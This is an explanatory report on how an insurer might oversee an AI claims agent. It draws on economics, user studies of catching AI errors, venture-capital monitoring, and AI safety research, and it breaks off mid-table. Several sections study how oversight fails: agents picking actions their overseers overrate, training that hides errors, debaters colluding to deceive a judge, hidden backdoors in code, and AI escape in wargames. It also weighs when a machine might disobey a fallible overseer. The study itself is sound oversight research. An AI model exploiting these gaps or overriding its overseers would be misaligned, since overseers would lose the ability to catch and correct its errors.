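The least able workers shouldn't check at all, because the effort would outweigh the benefit of the few errors they would find. As ability increases, checking becomes worthwhile and the best amount of effort rises. Beyond a certain point it falls again, because very able workers find most of the errors quickly. The share of errors caught never falls as ability increases. An insurer therefore can't judge its reviewers by the time they spend, since a short review may come from someone very skilled or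 from someone with too little skill to make further checking worthwhile.

Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in ability can produce very different behaviour. In their basic model, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is almost always to delegate everything or nothing. In their main illustration, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI system gets 65% right. By their formulas, a fairly efficient worker just below a certain checking ability does every task by hand. A worker just above it delegates every task and catches about 35% of the system's errors, so the better checker has a slightly lower overall success rate, about 74%. The worker accepts the extra mistakes because delegating saves effort, but the employer loses more from each mistake than the worker does.

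The sudden jump depends on that straight line. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of their work and the change becomes gradual, though workers may still delegate too much.

Huang and colleagues also apply the model to one clinician who diagnosed X-rays with and without an AI system. Across 38 cases, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% of the time with the system, which matched them 36.8% of the time by itself. Using the system saved about a third of the clinician's time. The model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the system's errors and should have worked alone. But the gap between 44.7% and 39.5% is only two cases, and they present this as an illustration rather than a test.

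The insurer can decide which claims a specialist reviews, but the specialist decides how carefully to review them. If the insurer can observe that effort, it can reward the specialist for it directly. In the model, such rewards lead more workers to check what they delegate.

### When a knowledgeable overseer discourages the agent

A better-informed overseer may also change how hard the agent tries. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the agent finds out, she approves his proposal, because she might choose something worse herself. The agent then has real authority, even though the principal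 could have overruled him.

The agent's work affects the outcome only when the principal is uninformed. If she is informed with probability E, and he gains b from his favourite project, his best effort e satisfies

(1 − E) × b = g′(e),

where g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort. The more often she is informed, the less he tries.

Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth 100 to her, the agent's is worth 80 to her on average, and his chance of finding it is 1 − E, where E is her chance of being informed. If she is informed 20% of the time, her expected payoff is 71.2, before subtracting the cost of her own research. If she is informed 50% of the time, it falls to 70, although it would have risen to 82 had he kept trying as hard as before. At 80%, it is 83.2. A moderately informed principal can therefore do worse than a less informed one, while a very well-informed principal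 hardly needs the agent's initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that principals should keep the decisions they already know well and consider delegating those where they depend on the agent's research.

This applies only partly to AI, because overruling a model with fixed weights doesn't change how it handles the next file. But its vendor might spend less on computation if specialists redo most of the work anyway, and training that doesn't reward rejected proposals could make a model less likely to suggest unusual ones.

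The best amount of checking also depends on the task. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model, in which an agent searches for a good project, with cases such as tax evasion or embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and closer monitoring clearly improves behaviour. Deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe is closer to those cases, so the insurer needn't worry much that checking will discourage its agent. Devising a settlement for a complicated dispute is more like searching for a good project.

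Aghion and Tirole's account of real authority is more directly useful to the insurer. If the insurer asks generalists to approve injury settlements they can't assess, they will mostly approve whatever the agent proposes, and the agent will in effect decide the claims. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal with too many decisions to make also ends up mostly approving what a subordinate proposes. They also find that a subordinate whose aims differ from the principal's may withhold information that would help her overrule him.

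### Deferring to an overseer who makes mistakes

The agent may sometimes have good reason to think its overseer is wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine should let a human stop it if its goal is to satisfy her preferences but it is uncertain what they are. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her decision. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting immediately, because she blocks only harmful actions.

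When overseers can make mistakes, a more confident AI agent needs a more expert overseer to justify deferring. Suppose a claims agent estimates a 90% chance that a payment is correct, and that paying gains $100 if it is correct and loses $500 if it isn't. On average, paying immediately is worth $40 and waiting for an overseer who never errs is worth $90. Waiting for a fallible overseer is better than paying immediately only if she is right more than 64% of the time. If the agent's estimate is 99%, she has to be right more than 95% of the time.

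Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting is best when

σ² × R > |μ| × C.

R measures how strongly the overseer's chance of approving the action rises with its true value, and C is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. The agent has more reason to wait for her decision when it is uncertain and she is discerning, and less when it has a strong expectation about the action's value or she overrules it often. One example of a bad overseer is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who shouldn't have access to an off switch. Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants would make it defer more often but also make it less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several other kinds of imperfect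 human and finds that the machine defers to them only if it is uncertain.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that infers what a human wants from a series of orders she gives it. If its model of her is correct, the best such machine does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better if she makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the machine can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because mistaken orders are poor evidence.

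If the machine's model leaves out something the overseer cares about, the machine disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, a claims agent with no concept of hardship might treat a specialist's urgent payments to ill claimants as random errors and start ignoring them. Irrelevant features in the model do much less harm, because they make the machine more obedient and it still learns the overseer's preferences in the end.

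Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a machine's model of human preferences is missing features. The machine obeys the first ten orders and checks how often the preferences it infers from a single order would have led it to follow that order. If they often would not have, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should go on obeying. In simulations with missing features, this approach worked better than relying on the inferred preferences, and it worked equally well when no features were missing. Milli and colleagues want machines eventually to judge when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until then.

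All this work assumes the agent shares the human's aims. An agent with other aims could use an overseer's mistakes as an excuse to ignore her. The insurer should therefore decide for itself which overseers are reliable enough, and let the agent record its disagreement but not act on it.

### When the agent knows more than its overseer

The choice between specialists and generalists assumes that someone can catch most of the errors. This may not be true when an agent knows things about its own work that no overseer knows. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has written about this as the problem of *informed oversight*. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Informed oversight* considers an agent that tries to maximise a score set by its overseer. The score has to be an estimate of the action's true value that is *efficient* relative to the agent, which means that the agent can't predict whether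 the score will be too high or too low. If it can, it can get a higher score by choosing actions that the overseer overrates.

A generally more capable overseer may still not meet this condition. For example, a specialist may be much better than the agent at valuing a damaged kitchen, yet be unable to tell from a plausible figure that the agent copied it from the repairer's estimate.

Training on the overseer's scores can make the problem worse. Suppose the agent makes 50 errors a week, and generalists can recognise 25 of them. The vendor retrains the agent on their findings until those 25 errors disappear. The generalists now find nothing, and anyone who assumes they still catch 50% of errors will conclude that the agent makes none, although it still makes 25 a week. The generalists can't recognise any of the remaining errors, so more checks by the same people won't reveal them.

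One possible remedy is to show the overseer the agent's reasoning as well as its action. The LessWrong version of the entry *informed oversight* points out that this works only if the overseer understands something about how the agent thinks. Another is to reward the agent for explaining its actions. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, notes that this incentive fails when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action, which is when the overseer most needs one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an extreme case where a plan tampers with the cameras that people use to judge its results. The model that predicts the footage may contain the information that something is wrong, but people see only reassuring footage.

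Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when AI overseers are weaker than the systems they check. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other to maintain it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a player 400 points behind an opponent wins about one game in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

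| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right in half the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than chance. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

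How quickly the overseer falls behind depends on the task. In the debate experiment with the clearest results, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained much more from general ability than the overseers did. Stronger attackers more often produced a hidden fault that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot.

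The estimates already assume the best number of steps in *nested* oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent ten times out of eleven, and the target system is 800 points stronger. By the paper's formula, checking it directly succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. Adding more steps lowers the overall success rate again, because the oversight fails if any step fails. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single step is best.

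These figures don't predict how well people will oversee a claims agent, because the researchers instructed models to play the roles and took the general ability scores from a public chatbot ranking. But the decline matters for any checking budget. If specialists caught only 10% of errors, a check would pay for itself only when the error rate exceeded 20%.

### Helping a weaker overseer

The insurer could break a decision into parts that a generalist can judge, such as whether the policy covers the event, whether the invoice is genuine and whether the amount is reasonable. If three such checks cost $6 in total and caught 80% of errors, they would be the best choice for error rates between 1.5% and 8%, replacing the specialist over much of that range. This assumes that each error can be found by checking one part alone. An injury and an accident report may each look plausible even though that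 accident couldn't have caused that injury. If a third of errors could be found only by comparing parts, the separate checks would catch 53% of errors and would never be the best choice.

Second opinions are useful if different reviewers miss different errors. Two generalists who miss errors independently catch 75% of them for $8. Adding the second generalist is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 3.2%, and at those rates a single specialist is already better. A generalist and a specialist together catch 95% for $14, but this is better than the specialist alone only when the error rate is above 16%. If an error costs $5,000, that 16% threshold drops to 1.6%, so second opinions make most sense for expensive claims. If both reviewers have learned the same mistaken reading of the policy, the second may add nothing.

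AI assistance could raise a generalist's catch rate more cheaply. A tool that raised it from 50% to 70% for an extra $1 a claim would make generalists the best choice from 1.4% to 5%. The tool has to find errors that the generalist would miss, and the generalist has to recognise when its warnings are right. A tool built on the same model as the agent may miss the same errors.

Debate is one method meant to help overseers who can't judge the work directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and each has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. Engels and colleagues note that this assumes the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. Some positions may also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true. On one of the study's four question sets, more capable judges did hardly better than weaker ones, so an insurer would have to test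 debate on its own insurance claims before relying on it.

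## How well experts and novices catch AI errors

In the insurer example, we assumed that specialists catch 90% of errors and generalists catch 50%. Catch rates in experiments are mostly lower, even for experts, and how much experts outperform novices depends on the kind of error.

"Expertise" here can mean *subject knowledge*, such as what a claims specialist knows about claims; *experience with AI tools*, which is practice in directing them; or *skill at checking*, which is the ability to think of what might be wrong and find evidence that would reveal it. Someone can know a great deal about insurance, or use AI agents every day, and still be bad at checking.

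### Subject knowledge

The clearest comparison comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which means that it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants had rated their own skill in Python:

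| Self-rated skill | Participants | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The advanced programmers fixed defects at more than three times the beginners' rate, but the groups were tiny. The beginners fixed about two defects out of 12, and the advanced group about eight out of 14. Even if each defect counts as a separate trial, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 45% for beginners and from 33% to 79% for advanced programmers. The trend across the three groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). Results also varied at least as much by defect as by programmer, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another.

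Experts had a much smaller advantage in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals at a large technology company. Data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers had 30 minutes to work with an AI agent on a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions pointed out that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. Without guidance, the agent built this measure from the same variables it then used to predict it. The model looked about 90% accurate but was only predicting a measure made from its own inputs, a flaw known as label leakage.

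Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-reported experience, practice and confidence in seven areas of data science. Fifteen participants trained a model. Among them, the flaw was present and went unnoticed in the work of seven of the nine novices (78%) and four of the six experts (67%). One more expert with the flaw would have made the experts' rate higher than the novices'. The only two participants who showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided the problem were expert data scientists, which suggests that deep knowledge of the subject helped, though most of the experts still missed the flaw.

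Experts' knowledge also helped little when they didn't use it. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%, but three experts scored zero. One of them had handed the whole task to several AI subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. The experts who questioned the agent's choices understood their work much better, but they finished less of it. An insurer that judges specialists by the number of files they close may therefore discourage them from using their knowledge.

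### What success in a coding session measures

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a much larger study, seems to confirm that expertise helps. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, from about 235,000 people. Sessions with users rated as novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. The comparison adjusts for the type and estimated value of the work, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

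The AI model Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript on a five-point scale. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way round. The rating measures expertise in the task rather than the person's general expertise, so an accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert when specifying the rules for a reconciliation script. This is a sensible way to separate subject knowledge from programming skill. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This small gap supports the view that understanding the problem matters more than being able to code.

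But success in a session is a poor measure of error detection. A session counts as a verified success if a classifier judges that the user achieved their goal and there is at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. A session can meet this standard because the agent made no mistakes to catch, or because the user missed one. The silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment passed the automatic checks and usually left the participant confident, so many of those oversight failures could have counted as verified successes. Conversely, a user who spots a serious flaw and abandons the work has overseen the agent well, but the session may count as a failure.

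Claude was more likely to give a high expertise rating to users who corrected the agent, so the data can't independently show that experts correct it more often. Anthropic acknowledges that every classification depends on a model's reading of the transcript, and that it can't observe whether anyone later used the code. The study is good evidence that people who understand a task get more out of an agent. For the insurer's question, however, a study of 36 programmers and a set of known defects is more informative than 400,000 sessions with no record of which errors were present.

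### Skill at checking

Nearly everyone in the programming experiment checked something. In 65 of the 71 usable tasks with silent defects, participants did more than run the required test, yet they fixed only 28 of the defects. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each check got in the two rounds of the experiment:

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
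| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

The totals for fixed defects include one in each round that a participant found by a different route.

The biggest loss came early, when people used generic checks. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a member's balance ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work probably would not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, a claims reviewer who adds up an invoice again can confirm the total but won't discover that the policy lapsed before the accident.

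Participants also misread good evidence. In five of the 35 tasks where a test exposed the defect, they didn't realise what the result meant.

After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of defects fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks were better aimed, and they recognised 19 of the 20 defects they exposed, compared with 11 of 15 before. This suggests that feedback on missed errors can improve checking within an hour or so, which would help an organisation with few experts. But there was no comparison group without feedback, so practice or suspicion could also explain the gain. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap.

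In Ma and colleagues' study, participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI help. Most of the errors stated openly in the text were caught by more than half of them, and 70% objected when the analysis wrongly left out people who didn't use the product under study. Nobody caught a passage that interpreted a negative correlation when the reported correlations were practically zero, an error readers could find only by comparing the passage with the numbers. Checking the agent's written justification for a claim decision requires the same kind of comparison, so a specialist who only reads the justification may do no better than a generalist.

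Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked well. Participants in the programming experiment rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 79% of the silent defects they failed to fix. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of that difference must be repair time, so the figures don't show that a slower review would have caught more.

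### Experience with AI tools

In the programming experiment, people who often delegated long tasks to AI agents were no more thorough and no better at fixing defects than people who rarely did. The study had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit, though it did detect an effect of programming skill.

Other evidence suggests that familiarity with agents offers little protection against missing their errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each of 12 technology employees with some experience of agents. The studies didn't compare experts with novices, and the tasks needed no specialist knowledge. In the first study, participants asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six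 cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them ended up with the right answer.

The second study tested different summaries of the agent's work. When the answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage that mistake, because the sequence of steps can look sensible even when the agent carried one out badly.

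The third study combined the more promising features into a new display and compared it with the ordinary record of the agent's actions. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from fewer false alarms. They were faster with the new display, but when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. An insurer that bought such a display would probably get faster reviews and more confident reviewers, and might wrongly conclude that it was catching more errors.

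People who know how to use agents can also delegate the checking. Two participants in Ma and colleagues' study had the agent review its own work. Both submitted complete notebooks, but neither caught the label leakage. The language model that the researchers used to help grade the notebooks also sometimes missed the leakage, and the human graders had to correct its scores.

### When the reviewer knows less than the AI system

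Lack of subject knowledge is most dangerous when an AI system is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people recruited online to answer two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. On their own they did little better than chance. After talking to the model they got 71% right, but copying its direct answers would have got them 75%.

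Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. They answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly (38%), but that overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. The researchers credit 40 correct answers (21% of the 192) to the participants' own work in drawing out contradictions or piecing together information. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall.

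Even with more time and better pay, people did not outperform the model in a second study. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They got about 74% right, while the model's answers were again right 75% of the time. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Experience in medicine, law or invented languages had no significant effect in the second study, but this is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Participants reported whether they had such experience, and the analysis measured its effect across all the questions together. If medical experience helped only with the questions on surgery, including the questions on contracts and Lojban grammar would have made the benefit harder to detect. The study therefore shows how people without much relevant knowledge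 perform, but hardly tests whether specialists would do better.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They concluded that the participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, which fits the idea that subject knowledge helps a reviewer only where the system lacks it. Both of Recchia and colleagues' studies used OpenAI models from 2023, and newer models have fewer such gaps in their knowledge. A claims specialist may still have an advantage in local knowledge, such as which repairers inflate their invoices, long after losing any advantage in insurance law.

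### Noticing an error without correcting it

So far, an error has counted as caught once a check finds it, but the insurer saves money only if someone then corrects it. In the programming experiment, participants recognised 30 defects by testing for them and fixed 26 (87%). If the insurer's specialists noticed 90% of errors and corrected 87% of those, their effective catch rate would be 78%.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) more fully separated noticing errors from correcting them. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, first without AI help. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The study had no novice group, so it measures how well these experts did but not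 their advantage over novices.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They caught larger errors more often, spotting 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Yet they revised their own scores in 21% of the cases with a planted error, hardly more than the 17% where the AI score was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

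In this design, though, doing nothing was often the right response. The experts had already recorded their own scores, so an expert who rejected a planted score could protect a good judgement by leaving their own score unchanged. At a claims desk, the agent's decision usually takes effect unless the reviewer changes it, so a reviewer who feels uneasy but does nothing lets the error through. The insurer could hold the payment whenever a reviewer records a disagreement, until a second person has looked at it. For the most expensive claims, it could have specialists write down their own decision before they see the agent's.

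False alarms also matter. If reviewers with these rates checked all 1,000 weekly claims and the agent had decided 1.5% of them wrongly, they would object to about seven of the 15 wrong decisions and almost 100 of the correct ones. Claims reviewers will probably raise fewer false alarms, because deciding most claims is less subjective than scoring a teaching video. But even at a much lower false-alarm rate, most objections to a good agent would be mistaken, and reviewers who learn this may stop objecting.

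The study also shows how narrow expertise can be. One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts, whose expertise was in teaching rather than biology, accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI system flagged the mistake. Similarly, a specialist in property claims may be little better than a generalist at judging a disputed injury.

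### How large the expert advantage is

The best available estimate is that people with strong subject knowledge fix a little over three times as many hidden errors as beginners. This estimate comes from about 26 tasks in one programming experiment, so the true ratio could easily be much smaller or larger. The advantage nearly disappeared in Ma and colleagues' study, where time was short and the agent's output looked complete but had a flaw in how the analysis was constructed. It can also disappear when experts don't look closely or when the error is outside their field.

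Much of the benefit of expertise may come from a working knowledge of the subject rather than mastery. In Anthropic's data, intermediate users did nearly as well as experts. But in the programming experiment, the gap between intermediate and advanced programmers was 18 percentage points, almost as large as the 22-point gap between beginners and intermediates. Anthropic measured completed work, while Dissanayake and colleagues measured repaired defects, so the results may differ because checking work takes more knowledge than completing it.

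None of these experiments supports the 90% catch rate that the example assumes for specialists. The researchers chose or planted errors that were hard to see, so an insurer's staff may well do better on ordinary mistakes. But if its specialists caught 57% of errors, as the advanced programmers did, the best choice of reviewer would depend on how many the generalists caught. At the example's prices, generalists would find more errors per dollar than the specialists if they caught 39%, but fewer if they caught 17%. An insurer can't tell from job titles which case applies to its staff.

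### Measuring catch rates with planted errors

The insurer can test how well its staff catch errors by planting some in the claims they review. Real mistakes the agent has made are the best source, because invented ones may be easier or harder to spot. The insurer copies such a mistake into a suitable file, makes the claim look like any other, keeps the correct answer on record and ensures that no payment or refusal can take effect.

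Someone should first confirm that a careful reviewer could find each error from the file. Dong and colleagues changed 34 scores but discarded eight because experts disagreed about the right score or judging it required knowledge from outside the video. Without this step, the insurer would blame its reviewers for missing errors they couldn't have found from the file.

Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of each group's catch rate. If specialists find 18 out of 20 and generalists find 10 out of 20, their true catch rates are probably between 70% and 97% for specialists and between 30% and 70% for generalists. That is enough to show that the specialists are better, but not to calculate a checking threshold precisely. If each group finds the same share of 100 planted errors, the ranges narrow to about 83% to 94% and 40% to 60%. At five planted claims a week for each group, this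 takes 20 weeks, and the checks cost $1,000 for specialists and $400 for generalists. The errors should vary, since a hundred copies of the same forged invoice would mostly measure whether staff can spot that forgery.

The insurer should keep separate results for each kind of claim and each kind of error. It should also record whether reviewers corrected the error and how often they objected to correct decisions, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything will get the best score.

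Planted errors have to be rare, because reviewers who often meet errors have good reason to stay suspicious. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of the AI scores that the experts saw, and a third of the programming tasks contained a silent defect. Tests with so many errors probably overstate how well reviewers would do when only 1.5% of decisions are wrong. Five planted claims among several hundred would also disturb normal work much less. Staff should know that the insurer plants errors, but not when or where. They should learn afterwards which ones they missed, since such feedback may have helped the programmers improve.

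This method can't measure how well reviewers catch errors that nobody at the insurer has recognised. Having two people independently check the same sample of real claims partly solves this. If one reviewer finds 18 errors and the other finds 12 of those 18, the second reviewer's catch rate is about 67%. The estimate is too high if both tend to miss the same errors, as the 12 teaching experts did with the biology error, so the second reviewer should have a different background from the first.

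## Evidence from investors and other human overseers

Planted errors show how well a reviewer checks a claim, but not how an organisation should change its checking over months or years. Investors have faced that problem for decades. A venture capital (VC) firm invests in a young company whose founders know far more about the business than the firm does. It often takes years to learn whether the investment was good. Until then, the firm has to decide how often to visit, whether to take a board seat and when to release more money.

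In *Venture Capitalists As Principals*, Kaplan and Stromberg (2001) describe how VC firms protect themselves by screening companies before they invest, writing contracts that give them certain rights, and monitoring and advising companies afterwards. For the insurer, these correspond roughly to testing the agent, limiting its permissions and auditing its decisions. Kaplan and Stromberg find that the three are closely linked. For example, investors notice while screening a company where they could help it later, and they write the contract so that they can monitor it.

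### Where investors look most closely

Venture capital firms often release their money in stages, and before each stage they can examine the company and refuse to continue. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) studied a random sample of 794 companies and found that investors monitored more often in industries with few tangible assets and heavy spending on research. Outsiders struggle to judge how such companies are doing, and there is little equipment to sell if they fail. Investors therefore monitored more when the work was harder and riskier, much as the threshold rule recommends. But Gompers compared kinds of company, so his result doesn't show whether investors monitor a particular founder less as that founder builds a good record.

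Staging also changes what happens if the overseer does nothing. A startup runs out of money unless its investors invest again, whereas an AI agent normally keeps working until someone stops it. The insurer could authorise its agent to decide up to 500 injury claims, after which a specialist would have to examine a sample and renew the permission before it could continue. If the specialists were too busy to do this, the agent would have to wait.

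Investors also tighten oversight when a company replaces its chief executive. In *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms*, Lerner (1995) found that VC firms take more board seats around that time, while the number of other outside directors stays the same. A new chief executive is a little like a new model version, because the existing track record belongs to a predecessor. But companies often replace a chief executive because something has gone wrong, so the investors may have been reacting to the trouble rather than to the change of leader.

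Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) report that investors also take more control rights in riskier companies, and that the monitoring they expect to do is related to the terms of the contract. An insurer that uses its agent for riskier claims might similarly need to restrict the agent's permissions as well as check its work more closely.

The most direct measurements come from *How Can Monitoring Benefit Investors?* (Fu, 2024), which analysed 85 billion location signals from mobile phones near the offices of American investors and startups between 2018 and 2023. Fu assumed that a phone belonged to an investor's employee if it spent many working days a month near that investor's office, and counted a meeting when the phone then stayed near one of the investor's companies during working hours. The paper gives the minimum stay as 30 minutes in its introduction and 10 minutes in its data section, so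 the broad patterns are more reliable than the exact number of meetings. The data also leave out video calls, which must have replaced many visits during the pandemic.

Investors visited weak companies more often than strong ones, and early-stage companies more often than mature ones. They also visited larger or closer companies more often. When more investors shared a deal, the company had more meetings in total, but each investor attended fewer. They may have divided the work sensibly, or each may have relied on the others to do it. An insurer whose claims department and compliance team both audit the agent should find out which is happening.

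Fu is puzzled that underperforming companies take up more than 90% of investors' monitoring time but produce less than 5% of their profits. This is less puzzling if the value of a visit is the difference it makes, because a struggling company may change course after a visit, while an outstanding one might have succeeded anyway. For the same reason, the insurer's injury claims deserve most of its specialists' time, even if windscreen policies earn most of its profit.

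These patterns fit the idea that investors watch a company less as they come to trust it, since mature and successful companies have better records. But successful companies may simply need less help, and Fu did not measure what investors believed about the founders. *The Importance of Trust for Investment* (Bottazzi, Da Rin and Hellmann, 2016) measures trust with surveys of how far people in one European country trust those in another. Investors were more likely to back companies from countries they trusted. But when trust was higher, they also tended to make more use of contracts that gave them control under certain conditions, so trust did not simply replace formal protection. Trust in a nationality is very different from trust based on hundreds of checked decisions, and none of these studies followed both trust and monitoring within the same relationship.

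### Whether closer monitoring improves results

*The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, by Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend, uses new airline routes to test whether monitoring helps companies. Investors choose which companies to watch closely, so simply comparing those companies with the rest can't show whether monitoring works. A new route can change how closely an investor monitors a company for reasons unrelated to the company itself. For example, in 1988 Delta introduced a direct flight from Boston to Salt Lake City, which shortened the journey from Flagship Ventures, near Boston, to Anesta, a Salt Lake City drug company it already funded. If visits help, Anesta's results should have improved after 1988 compared with those of companies whose investors' journeys had not changed.

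The data covered 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006. A new route shortened the round trip between investor and company in 1,131 pairs, by about two hours on average. These companies then produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1 percentage point, and their chance of either going public or selling for more than $25 million rose by about 1.4 points.

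A boom in Salt Lake City could have brought both new flights and new patents. Bernstein and colleagues allowed for this by comparing companies in the same metropolitan area in the same year, and made a similar adjustment for the investors' location. They found no improvement before the routes opened, and most of the effect appeared one to two years afterwards. The gains came mainly from shorter journeys for the lead investor, who normally does most of the monitoring. Easier access for investors therefore probably caused the improvement.

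It is less clear what the investors did with that access. Bernstein and colleagues couldn't observe visits, so the study estimates the effect of a shorter journey, not of one more visit. They also surveyed VC investors. Of the 306 who replied, 83% agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit a company more often, and 83% agreed that direct flights help investors give companies better advice. An investor who finds a discrepancy in the accounts is doing roughly what a claims reviewer does, but one who introduces the founder to a customer is not. Extra patents seem more likely to come from good advice than from catching mistakes.

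Fu looked at whether monitoring also benefits the investor. To separate cause from effect, he used the number of unrelated people who passed both offices outside working hours as a sign of how easy the journey was that month. He estimates that doubling the number of meetings raises a VC firm's chance of investing the following year in a future "unicorn", a startup worth over $1 billion, by 2.74 percentage points, which would nearly double the average rate of about 2.8%. Such a large effect needs confirmation, and the estimate assumes that the number of passers-by affects later deals only through visits.

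Fu attributes this to founders recommending helpful investors to one another. In the year after a firm doubled its meetings, the chief executives it attracted had about eight more months of experience as founders. The insurer can't expect this benefit from auditing its agent, because AI agents don't choose which insurer to work for.

### Why observed monitoring can mislead

Overseers usually check most where they expect trouble, which can make useful checks look harmful. Suppose the insurer's specialists review every injury claim and no windscreen claims, and catch 90% of the errors they see:

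| | Injury claims | Windscreen claims |
|---|---|---|
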